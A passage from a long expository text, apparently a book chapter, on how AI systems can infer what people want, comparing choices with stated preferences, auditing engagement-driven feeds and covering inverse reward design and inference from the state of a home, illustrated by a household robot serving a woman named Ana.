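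The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by treating choice as the standard. If Ana takes cake under all conditions, cake ranks higher, and the analyst doesn't ask whether she secretly hates it. The method can rank fewer options as choices become less consistent, and almost none if nearly every choice depends on how the options are displayed.

Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst recover more of the ranking by discarding choices that people made under a misunderstanding. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look left before crossing, which doesn't show that they want to be hit. The analyst needs evidence from outside the choice, such as what the person noticed, and has to decide which kinds of confusion disqualify a choice and what counts as an ancillary condition. For Sen's polite dinner guest, taking the last apple in the basket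 is a different option from taking one of several, but an analyst who didn't know about manners might treat the number of apples as irrelevant. This method therefore also relies on normative assumptions, though the analyst has to state them openly.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the wider project of correcting choices for error. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), they argue that many behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but the shell distorts them before the person acts. On this view, an economist who removes the distortions should find out what the person really wants. Infante and his colleagues think psychology doesn't support this picture, because the processes that explain people's choices, such as attention and memory, don't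 need to contain a consistent ranking at any point.

In a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is on prominent display, even a customer with perfect information, attention and self-control could want cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. Her desire depends on what she has just seen, but it involves no false belief or slip in reasoning, so there is no error to correct. There may be no answer to which dessert she really prefers.

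This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann, who argue that behaviour can't identify a person's true reward function but don't deny that the person has one. The objection is strongest when a choice depends on framing or display, and weaker when people are wrong about facts. The visitor to Britain wants to cross safely, and an observer can say so without supposing that she has a consistent ranking of everything else. Most of the objection also doesn't apply to Bernheim and Rangel's basic ranking, because it leaves options unranked when choices between them conflict and doesn't assume an inner agent who would rank them.

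Sugden has argued elsewhere that economists should give people more opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, instead of satisfying a purified ranking. Ana's robot could follow this advice by putting the cake and the fruit side by side. This would be harder when it shops on Friday for the whole week, because it has to decide what will be in the kitchen before Ana sees any of it.

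## Checking inferred preferences against what people say they want

Ana's robot plans each Friday's shopping from what she ate the week before. She tends to finish any open bag of crisps, so for years she has bought only small bags. The robot notices that crisps go quickly and orders larger bags. She eats more, so it orders more. It now predicts very accurately what she will eat, but she wishes it would stop ordering so many crisps.

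Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe a similar case in which a "smart pantry" keeps buying bigger bags of Doritos. They call this an inversion problem because the developer has to work backwards from data on behaviour to a state of mind. They compare the developer to a submarine commander using sonar, who knows only how long each sound takes to return. Converting that time into a distance requires knowing how fast sound travels in water of that temperature, pressure and saltiness. If the commander has the wrong speed, the distance will be wrong no matter how many echoes are measured.

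Developers often train software to read X-rays by having it predict radiologists' diagnoses. Radiologists may make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and software that predicted their diagnoses perfectly would repeat the errors they made when tired. Testing the predictions on new data doesn't reveal the problem, because a test against other radiologists' diagnoses could mark those errors as correct. Kleinberg et al. knew of no such software that allowed for fatigue, and developers usually don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

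The developer therefore needs a different kind of evidence, and the simplest way to get it is to ask people what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that the answers alone can't show which behaviour is a mistake, because answering is behaviour too. But choices and answers tend to go wrong for different reasons, so comparing them can expose errors that neither would alone.

### A user with two selves

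In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) worked out what happens when a platform wants to please its users but can see only how much they watch, so it treats time spent as a measure of satisfaction.

Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that impulse may keep the user there too long.

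Let v be the average value of an item to the reflective self, and W the value of what the user could have done with the time. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q, and the impulsive self carries the user on with probability p. A session then has two stages. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but impulse keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W. Adding the stages gives

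average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose Ana watches short cookery videos. She wants ten on average, so q is 0.9. Each is worth 1.5 to her and takes time worth 1.

| Chance that impulse carries her on | Average number of videos | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 83.3% | 15 | 0 |
| 90% | 19 | −4 |

The platform can measure how many videos Ana watches but not her utility. If it tries more tempting videos, her sessions will get longer and the platform will conclude that she likes the change, although each step makes her worse off.

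In the paper's complete formula, utility never falls below zero, because a reflective self that foresees a loss will not open the app. At 90 percent Ana would stay away, so the average session would be zero videos long, not 19. The figure of −4 applies only if something gets her started without that decision, such as a friend sending her a video. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this explains why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. They also proved that if the platform can change only the strength of impulse, the setting that produces the longest sessions gives the user exactly zero utility. For Ana, that setting is the third row of the table.

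### When longer sessions are a good sign

Session length and utility both rise if the platform improves the videos without making them more tempting. If Ana comes to want 20 videos instead of 10, and impulse plays no part, she watches 20 and her utility doubles to 10.

More often, tempting videos are also somewhat more enjoyable. Suppose the value of a video is 1.5 + 0.4p, which rises with the strength of impulse. As p goes from 0 to 50 percent, Ana's average session grows from ten videos to 11 and her utility rises from 5 to 6. Beyond that point, her sessions keep getting longer but her utility falls, reaching zero at about 18.6 videos. A platform that stopped at 11 would have served her well, but it would find no reason to stop in its data on session length.

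Kleinberg and colleagues proved that maximising session length is nearly as good as maximising utility when no item is very tempting and all items are about equally valuable. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling at a party. Both conditions matter. Even a user who never acts on impulse might watch 20 videos worth 1.2 each, for a utility of 4 after subtracting 1 per video for her time, when ten videos worth 1.5 each would have given her 5. This could happen if a cookery channel spread one recipe over a long series.

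Engagement can mislead even when users have no inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows each user two items per visit. Nearly everyone quite likes popular items, while niche items delight a few people and put off the rest. A click on a favourite counts the same as a click on something acceptable. If fans of niche items are rare enough, the platform gets the most clicks by never showing those items, so it never finds out who the fans are.

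They compared this with a policy of showing one item of each type until a user's choices suggest that she isn't a fan of niche items. When each visit counted 99 percent as much as the one before, the mixed policy lost 0.12 percent of clicks and raised utility by 53 percent. The size of the gain depends on the assumption that the rarer the fans are, the more each of them enjoys niche items. If 1 percent of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 points to each of them, against 1 point for a popular item. However, simulations with a smoother spread of tastes also showed a large gain in utility with a tiny loss of clicks.

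#### Telling the cases apart

A platform could survey users after their sessions and see whether longer sessions leave them more satisfied. In the two-selves model, satisfaction falls in very long sessions if impulse is more persistent than interest (p > q), so a falling trend is a warning that this may be the case.

Average utility can rise with session length even when impulse leaves a person much worse off overall. With impulse at 80 percent, the formulas give Ana an average utility of −0.3 for a session of nine videos and 4.4 for a session of 30, because in most of the very long sessions she really did want a lot of videos. From the survey, long sessions would look good for her, even though impulse takes away four of the five points she could have had on average.

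Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest asking people how much they want to watch. If Ana says she wants to watch ten videos but watches 14, the four extra videos imply that p/(1 − p) is 4, so p, the probability that impulse keeps her watching, is 80 percent. But the platform shouldn't aim only to eliminate the extra viewing, because quitting the app would eliminate it too.

Another test is to suggest a break. People who still want to watch will carry on afterwards, but those watching only on impulse will often leave. If many people leave, the videos are probably very tempting. The platform can also count how many people open the app. If a change makes sessions longer but fewer people come back, it has probably made users worse off.

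### What happens on real feeds

In experiments, people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier. This suggests that time spent on social media overstates how much people benefit from it, but it doesn't show which posts account for the gap. Several studies have therefore compared the posts that ranking algorithms choose with the posts people say they want.

Smitha Milli and colleagues checked inferred preferences against stated ones in a 2023 audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for each user with the newest posts from accounts the user followed, and asked users about both. The algorithm showed more emotional posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking posts by users'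 stated preferences reduced the anger but may also have shown people more of their own side's views.

Kleinberg et al. describe an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues (2022) that found a similar conflict. In the United States, the main feed ranked posts by white users' Black friends lower than posts by their white friends, and did the reverse for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Hindu users' Muslim friends lower. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content. When asked, users said they valued both groups' posts about equally.

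Users might have been unwilling to admit that they preferred their own group, but two findings that don't depend on what they admitted suggest that the feed had learned from quick reactions that users would not have endorsed on reflection. Facebook's algorithm for suggesting new friends, which learns from more deliberate choices, did not show the same bias. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

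#### One minute of scrolling and ten coins

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared quick and considered choices among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but their reactions while scrolling showed no such preference.

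The coins are a better measure than asking people whether they like reliable news, because giving a coin to one post means withholding it from another. But the study can't show how common the gap is between how people assign coins and what they react to. Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people about the gap, so they excluded four who didn't show one, and their final sample was only 20. They counted a gap whenever someone reacted to low-quality news after giving that category one coin or none. If they applied this limit to each post separately, it was easy to meet, since someone who spreads ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts gives six of them a single coin.

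In the interviews, the 20 participants built a news feed for one of three fictional people, using 15 posts. They mostly put trustworthy sources at the top. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total likes, shares and comments less than randomly ordered feeds did. The feeds included about as broad a mix of political views as that ranking. This is weak evidence against the worry about echo chambers, because the researchers had deliberately chosen a balanced set of posts and participants were deciding what somebody else should read.

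#### Helping people to say what they want

If people want something other than what the algorithm gives them, a platform could let them describe it. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* that people's first descriptions leave a lot out. They asked 400 Americans to describe a feed they would like. Half then answered questions from an AI interviewer about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. The other half wrote a second description using written guidance on the same points. A language model used each description to rank up to 20,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, and participants compared the two resulting feeds without being told which was which.

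| How participants made their second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview also raised the share of posts that participants liked from 50 to 56 percent, and cut the share they disliked from 28 to 22 percent. The results from the group with written guidance show that a second attempt isn't enough by itself. One participant had asked for live scores and trade rumours and got a feed full of soccer. The participant named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts only when the interviewer asked which sports mattered.

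The result shows that a developer shouldn't treat someone's first statement as the standard for judging an inference. It doesn't show that people prefer a feed based on their statements to one based on their behaviour, because both feeds came from the participant's own words. More detail didn't always improve the feed. Some participants found the interview feed repetitive, and one who had asked for *Star Wars* posts got fewer of them after adding other wishes, probably because few posts matched every wish.

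Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, asked people about broad values instead of topics. They used a list of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model scored how strongly each post on a person's own Twitter feed expressed each value, from 0 to 6. Each person's weight for a value ran from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more), and a post's rank depended on

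Σ weight of value × strength of that value in the post.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then compared Twitter's feed with one ranked by a value they held strongly, and said which contained more of that value. They were right 76 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set the weights themselves. They recognised their own feed 73 percent of the time if they had changed one slider, but only about 62 percent if they had changed more.

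Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the order of posts in the new feeds had almost no relation to Twitter's order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see, but shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero. The experiments tested whether people could recognise the feeds, not whether they preferred them, and Twitter had already selected every post in them. The experiments show that a platform can turn stated values into a ranking people recognise, which it would need to do before testing whether people are happier with that ranking.

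### Why statements can be wrong too

When Ana tells the robot that she wants more lentils, she may be describing the person she would like to be. If the robot buys lentils every week and she throws them away, her statement was a poor guide to what she would be glad to have. She may also give the answer she thinks a sensible person would give, particularly if the robot asks whether she would like to eat more healthily.

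Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this pressure by avoiding labels such as "divisive content" and having people build feeds for someone else. This probably made the answers more candid, but it also made them less informative about what participants wanted for themselves. Two of the 20 participants built feeds to hold people's attention, and one of them said this would be their goal if they were a company. Two others wanted a trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which sources were reliable, so they picked attention-grabbing posts. A developer looking only at these four feeds could not have told the two pairs apart.

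Questions can also change the preferences they are supposed to measure. In the study by Popowski and colleagues, people who had been through the interview gave lower ratings even to posts from their first feed, which they had described before the interview. The interview may have helped them notice what they wanted all along, or it may have made them fussier. The ratings would look the same either way. People's answers can change even when nobody has tried to influence them, as the studies of repeated ratings showed.

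### Why the reflective self should count

Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model avoids these difficulties by assuming that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones and that impulse interferes with them. Under this assumption, Ana's utility from watching 14 videos is 1, because the last four are worth nothing to her reflective self. If those four counted for the same 1.5 points each as the others because she enjoyed them, her utility would be 7, but the platform's data would be the same.

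One reason to favour the reflective self is that it can take more into account. When Ana decides on Friday how many crisps to buy, she can consider both how good they taste and how she will feel after a large bag. Once the bag is open, she thinks mostly about the next crisp. The reflective self can also partly satisfy the impulsive one, as Ana did by buying small bags instead of none. If the robot banned crisps because she had complained about eating too many, it would misread her reflective judgement as well as ignore her impulse.

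But reflection isn't always the better guide. Kleinberg et al. point out that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when people have had plenty of practice in a predictable setting. Ana, who has cooked for decades, may season a soup better by habit than by following the rule she gives when asked how she does it. People may also repeat others' disapproval when they reflect. If Ana grew up hearing that watching television is lazy, she may regret an evening of television that was good for her.

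Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's objection to the idea of an inner rational agent applies here too. Ana may have no settled view on how many cookery videos is too many until someone asks her. The case for putting reflection first is therefore strongest when a person holds the same view at different times and can say what she loses by choosing on impulse, and weaker when she can report only a vague feeling that she should have done something else.

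### Helping people reach judgements they endorse

In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) propose using AI systems to help people think a decision through, so that they choose as they would if they had carefully considered all the information available at the time. They call this reflective equilibrium, a term borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for moral judgements.

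They define a person's error as

error = D − D*,

where D is what the person chooses and D* is what they would choose on careful reflection. An economist who relies on revealed preference assumes that the error is zero. A recommender system usually allows for errors but assumes that they average out to zero. A policymaker who enrols workers in a pension automatically assumes that most of them err in the same direction, by saving too little. Ludwig and colleagues object that automatic enrolment may harm a worker who then borrows on a credit card to cover the lost income. They want a method that allows both preferences and errors to differ from person to person.

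Save More Tomorrow is a pension programme that the economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described in 2004. A consultant offered to meet 315 employees, and 286 agreed. Of those, 28 percent raised their savings immediately, 56 percent arranged to raise them at their next pay increase and 16 percent made no change. The consultant usually suggested an increase of at most 5 percentage points unless someone was willing to save more, because larger recommendations made people give up. The variety of choices suggests that one default would not have suited everybody, but it doesn't show that people would have made the same choices after full reflection.

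Sometimes people need only a clearer explanation. In New York City, 47 percent of people who received a court summons for a minor offence failed to appear. When researchers redesigned the form so that the time and place were easy to find, the number of absences fell by about 15 percent. Some people had therefore missed court because they were confused, though an observer might have inferred that they had decided to skip it. Most of the absences remained. Ludwig and colleagues put the original form through a language model, which produced a clear summary in seconds.

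They also suggest a way to test whether people have reached reflective equilibrium. A developer would give a small random sample of people more information and suggestions, and see how many change their minds. People who have already thought carefully should change their choices less often than others.

Someone who ignores all new information will also stick to their choice, so a developer using this test could mistake stubbornness for careful thought. An AI system that explains options could also talk people into one, and they might then defend it sincerely. The developer can guard against this by giving different people arguments for different options. Ana's preference for small bags is probably her own if she ends up with it whichever arguments she hears. If her answer depends on which argument the robot showed her, it reflects the robot's influence more than her preferences.

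### When choices and statements disagree

Suppose Ana empties every large bag of crisps but tells the robot that she wants to eat fewer. The robot should start by checking whether her choices and her statement are about the same thing, rather than aiming for an amount in between. She may mean fewer crisps on weekdays, or she may have been giving them to her nephew. The robot could show her the record and ask how many bags she would like in the house next week. Her answer would be easier to compare with her behaviour than an answer about whether she wants to eat well.

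The robot should ask at different times, including when she isn't hungry and when she has just enjoyed some crisps. If she gives the same answer each time, it is less likely to be a passing regret. If she says "two small bags" on Friday and "as many as possible" on Tuesday night, the robot should keep both answers and the times she gave them.

The robot can then let her act on what she said. On Friday, it offers to order two small bags of crisps and no large ones, and tells her she can cancel the arrangement at any time. If she accepts and is still happy with it a month later, her choices now support her statement. If she cancels it every week when she is calm, her wish to eat fewer crisps was probably aspirational. If she keeps the arrangement but buys a large bag on the way home after bad days, the robot still doesn't know how much those bags are worth to her, so it could ask her the next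 morning whether she was glad to have them.

A platform with millions of users can't ask all of them about every post, but it can ask a small random sample how long they wanted to stay and which posts they were glad to see, then use the answers to decide which behavioural signals to trust for everyone else. It should do this separately for different kinds of content, because longer viewing may be a good sign for science lessons and a bad one for celebrity gossip. It should also repeat the survey after changing the ranking, since a signal that used to match people's wishes may stop matching them once the algorithm starts to maximise it.

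Some disagreements between what the robot infers and what Ana says she wants will remain. The robot can follow her considered request and keep checking if a mistake would be minor and easy to reverse. For decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as those about her pension, it should explain the options and let her decide.

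## Recovering preferences that people do not express

The robot can compare Ana's choices with her statements only where she has made both. She would be upset if it threw out her grandmother's chipped mixing bowl to make room for a new one. But she has never had to choose between the bowl and anything else, and she hasn't thought to mention it.

A preference can be missing from the record for several reasons, and the reason determines what evidence could reveal it.

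| Why the preference is missing | Example | What could reveal it | What couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody offered the option | Ana has never seen okra on a menu | A taste of okra, or a question about it | More choices from the same menus |
| Nobody can choose it | Peace in the next century | What she says, and perhaps how she votes | A choice between the outcomes themselves |
| She takes it for granted | The robot shouldn't throw out the bowl | The state of her kitchen, or a question about the bowl | Her instructions |
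| She hides it | She finds her sister's visits tiring | Choices she makes in private | What she says in front of her sister |
| She gave it up | She stopped wanting something she couldn't have | Her history, or a real chance to have it | More choices like her present ones |
| She hasn't formed it | She has no view on whether a robot should greet her guests | Her reaction after trying it | Any record of the past |

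Peace in the next century is Hausman's example of something people can prefer but cannot choose. Ana may give money to a peace charity, but her gift depends on whether she thinks it will help as well as on whether she wants peace. If she gives nothing, she may not care about peace, or she may think £20 would make no difference. Asking her about her preference is more informative than observing whether she gives.

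Her preference for a dish that nobody has offered her is easier to infer. If the robot has estimated how much she likes salt, heat and crunch, it can use those estimates to score a new dish. The score will be unreliable if the dish has a feature that none of her earlier dinners had, such as okra's sliminess. Correcting the record of past menus would not help, because okra was never on them.

A builder should be more hesitant to look for preferences that Ana hides on purpose. If the robot works out that Ana's sister tires her and stops suggesting visits, it may reveal what Ana wanted to conceal.

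### Reading preferences from the state of the world

People who give a robot a task usually forget to say what it should leave alone. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that a robot can often infer these unstated preferences from its surroundings, because people have already arranged those surroundings to suit themselves. In the paper's example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

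The method is inverse reinforcement learning without the demonstration. The robot sees only the present state, s₀, and has to consider every history that could have led to it:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | θ),

where θ stands for the weights in Alice's reward function and the sum runs over every history that ends in s₀. The maximum-causal-entropy model gives the probability of each history. The robot then looks for the weights that make the present state most probable, allowing for what it believed beforehand.

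Suppose Ana can cross her hall by two equally convenient routes, one of which would knock over a vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she has a 50 percent chance of missing it on each crossing. If breaking it would lower her reward by 3 points and β = 1, her chance of missing it is 95 percent. If each crossing is a separate choice, the vase would survive ten crossings 0.1 percent of the time if she doesn't care and 62 percent of the time if she does. Finding it intact therefore favours the view that she cares by about 630 to 1. After a single crossing, the ratio would be less than 2 to 1. If the vase stood on a shelf she never passes, it would survive whether or not she cared, so the robot would learn nothing.

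Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, giving the robot an objective that usually left something out. They compared this robot with one that followed the objective literally, one that also avoided changing anything, and one that avoided changes it couldn't reverse.

| Situation | Literal | Avoids any change | Avoids irreversible change | Infers from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
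| A vase stands in the robot's way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A toy train moves around the room | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A basket holds two apples, and the robot has no objective | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| The train needs a battery, and the objective mentions the train | Succeeds | Partly | Partly | Succeeds |
| The train needs a battery, and the objective doesn't mention the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
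| The vase is far from Alice's usual path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that avoided any change broke the train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. The robot that inferred preferences from the state saw apples in the basket and picked more. When it saw that the train was running and one of two batteries was gone, it inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries. The evidence fits either inference almost equally well.

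The failure in the last row is the same as the one with the vase on the shelf. However, the robot avoided the distant vase when it didn't know where Alice had started and considered every possible starting place, because some of those journeys would have taken her past the vase. This success was partly luck, since the robot assumed she had been careful on journeys she may never have made.

The robot in these tests had an exact model of how its world worked and a hand-written list of features that might matter. It also needed to know how long Alice had been acting. Overestimating this time did little harm to inferences about what to avoid, but it spoiled inferences about what to do. For example, if the robot assumes that Alice took 100 steps to pick two apples, it will infer that she hardly wants apples.

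#### From grid worlds to homes

Jeon and colleagues fit this kind of evidence into their general formula by treating the state of the room as something people chose. If nobody has walked on the carpet, that counts as a choice to keep off it. But in a realistic setting, nobody can list all the histories that could have led to a given state.

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, trained neural networks to simulate backwards from what the robot sees. The algorithm then simulates forwards from those simulated starting points, using its current estimate of the user's reward function, and adjusts the estimate until the two simulations match. If the estimate wrongly rewards breaking a vase, the vase will be intact in the backward simulation and broken in the forward one, so the algorithm revises the estimate.

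From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on one leg, the algorithm learned to make the cheetah balance, though somewhat erratically. A much simpler method, which rewarded the cheetah for staying close to the snapshot, failed at this task. But the simpler method was better at making the cheetah run backwards, scoring 12,443 on average against 5,730 for the full algorithm. A policy trained on the true reward scored 13,361. These results show that an algorithm can infer a purpose from a state, but because all the snapshots came from software trained to do one thing well, they are only weak evidence about what it could infer about an owner from their home.

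Homes are harder to interpret. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess doesn't show how tidy he would like it to be. The algorithm also assumes that one person arranged everything, but several people may share a home, each working around the others. People also value things they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues mention the oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of human activity. A robot that looked only for signs of human effort would not infer that anyone wants it.

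The method also tends to favour leaving things as they are, because it assumes that people have been getting what they want. If Ana asks the robot to clear the hall, her request conflicts with what the robot has inferred from the state of the hall. Shah and colleagues added the reward function for the request to the inferred one, with an adjustable weight on the request, but they suggest that the robot might do better to tell the person about the conflict and ask what to do.

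### Treating a stated objective as evidence

Ana's request is incomplete evidence too, because she was thinking of the hall as it is today. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this idea to reward functions that people write by hand. A designer picks a reward function because it produces good behaviour in the situations she has in mind. It is therefore evidence about what she wants in those situations, and perhaps in no others. They assume that

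P(written rule | true rewards) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward from following the rule in the situations its author considered).

The noisy rationality model applies here too, with the written rule treated as the option the person chose. Suppose Ana writes a rule that scores dinners on taste and cost, thinking only of meals for herself, and then her nephew, who is allergic to nuts, comes to stay. For Ana's own dinners, a penalty of 0 and a penalty of 1,000 for serving nuts to someone with an allergy would have led to the same meals, so her rule is equally probable under both. The robot should therefore keep its prior estimate of that penalty, rather than take its absence from the rule as evidence that nuts are harmless.

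Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot whose designer had planned for dirt and grass but not for lava, which covered 5 percent of the squares on the test maps. Robots that treated the reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted and planned cautiously entered the lava less often than robots that took it literally, even when they had no lava detector. All the robots did worse when the designer's scores relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. The designers were simulated and their mistakes followed a simple pattern, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would handle real designers' mistakes.

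The cautious planning matters as much as the inference. If lava is equally likely to be worth 10 points or −10, its average value is 0, and a robot that maximises the average will drive through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot choose the plan with the best worst case. This creates a new problem, because reward functions have no natural zero. Suppose a mushroom dish could be 6 points better than soup or 2 points worse. If soup counts as 0, the mushrooms' worst case is −2, and the robot serves soup. If the mushrooms count as 0, the soup's worst case is −6, and the robot serves mushrooms. The robot picks whichever dish the builder used as the zero point. In the lava experiments, the zero point that worked best was the average of what the robot would have encountered in the situations the designer planned for.

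A cautious robot also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that it would steer around a giant pot of gold as well as lava. One remedy is to collect more rules. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward function for each environment and treats each one as evidence of the reward they intend. This made the designers' work easier and improved the results. Ana could write one rule for weekday dinners and another for dinners with guests. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same inference but adds questions for the designer to answer.

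### Choosing the most useful question

A robot that can ask only a few questions should ask the ones that will teach it most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possibility. Four equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 2 bits. The expected gain from a question is

H before the question − average H after the answer.

Suppose the robot has no idea whether Ana likes coriander or blue cheese in her soup. Each would make the soup either 3 points better or 3 points worse, so there are four equally likely combinations. With β = 1, the gains are:

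| Question | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Soup with coriander, or plain soup? | 0.72 bits |
| Soup with coriander and blue cheese, or plain soup? | 0.49 bits |
| Plain soup, or an omelette that she is known to like equally? | 0 bits |

If Ana says she wants the coriander, the robot becomes 95 percent sure that she likes it. Asking about both toppings at once is less useful, because if she likes one and dislikes the other, her preferences cancel out and she answers at random. The robot can't predict her answer to the last question either, but that answer has nothing to do with the toppings.

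Entropy measures uncertainty regardless of how much it matters, so a question about a garnish can score as highly as one about an allergy. A builder can correct for this by scoring each question by how much its answer would improve the dinners the robot serves.

#### Questions about what the lessons left out

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers robots that learn from incomplete demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from her laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. A robot that assumes the demonstrations show everything she cares about may conclude that she doesn't mind hot coffee near people, and it will waste its first questions correcting the error.

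Merker and colleagues use an earlier method to sort features into those the person taught well, those she neglected and those that are irrelevant. The robot keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the neglected ones and assumes the irrelevant ones hardly matter. The most informative questions are then about the neglected features. The robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about, so she knows what to look for when she compares two movements.

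In simulations, starting from these corrected beliefs improved the robot's performance by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten, compared with standard active learning. The largest gain, 30.8 percent, came after four questions in one of the kitchen tasks. Twelve people then answered questions about a simulated arm carrying coffee. The corrected beliefs and the explanations each made the inferred rewards more accurate, and they worked better together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but participants didn't significantly prefer having them. One participant wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the feature the robot had named. Similarly, in simulations where the lessons had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first but later became a disadvantage, because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the others.

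The experimenters had told participants what the robot should achieve and had told the robot which feature was missing. The study therefore shows that targeted questions can recover something a person knows but failed to teach, but not that they can uncover something she hasn't thought of. The robot can also ask only about features on its list, which is unlikely to include Grandmother's bowl.

#### Interviews and revealing actions

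An open-ended interview needs no such list. In the study of social media feeds by Popowski and colleagues, an AI interviewer got a participant to name sports that were missing from the first description. A language model could ask Ana what would annoy her about a stranger tidying her kitchen, and she might think of the bowl. Interviews suit preferences that people take for granted, because a question can bring them to mind, but are less suited to preferences that people are hiding. If Ana has no preference yet, the interview may prompt her to make one up.

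A robot can also learn by acting. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) proposes that a robot choose its actions so that the person's response reveals what they are trying to do. Ana's robot might put both rice and pasta on the counter and see which she reaches for. The robot then doesn't have to ask her, but this works only for goals she already has.

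### When a guess is a stereotype

Language models can also infer what people want without asking them. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a model receives examples of a user's past behaviour, the current instruction and a list of the preferences it can choose from, and must pick the one that matters for the task. The examples may reflect several preferences, so the model can't simply copy the most common pattern. It can find an unstated preference only if the developer thought to include it in the list.

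A robot might guess that Ana wants her mugs by the kettle because it has watched her or because it knows where most people keep mugs. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Meng and Carreno-Medrano (2025) distinguish four reasons people put household objects where they do. One is that people would usually expect to find the object there, which a robot can know without meeting Ana. Another is that she uses the object often and wants it within reach, which depends on her own habits. The other two are how well objects fit the space and whether people use them together. When Meng and Carreno-Medrano gave a planner the importance that participants attached to each reason, its arrangements closely matched the participants' own.

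A good guess about someone's preferences combines knowledge of people in general with knowledge of that person. Suppose 80 percent of people want their mugs by the kettle and the rest want them by the sink, so a robot starts with odds of 4 to 1 for the kettle. It then sees Ana put mugs by the sink three times, and each observation is three times as likely if she prefers the sink as if she prefers the kettle. The odds become 27 to 4 in favour of the sink, a probability of about 87 percent. The robot's first guess, based only on people in general, becomes a stereotype if the robot presents it as knowledge of Ana or sticks to it after her behaviour has outweighed it.

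Average accuracy won't reveal the difference, because a model that predicts "kettle" for everyone is right 80 percent of the time. A developer could instead check the guesses about people who differ from the majority, which that model would always get wrong. The developer could also swap the records of two people of the same age, job and nationality. If the guesses don't follow the records, the model isn't using them. Or the developer could keep the record and change the description of the person. With only one or two observations, the guess may reasonably change, but the description should matter less as the record grows.

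### Preferences that people have given up

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and no longer wants them. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to criticise the utilitarian idea of judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster called preferences formed this way adaptive.

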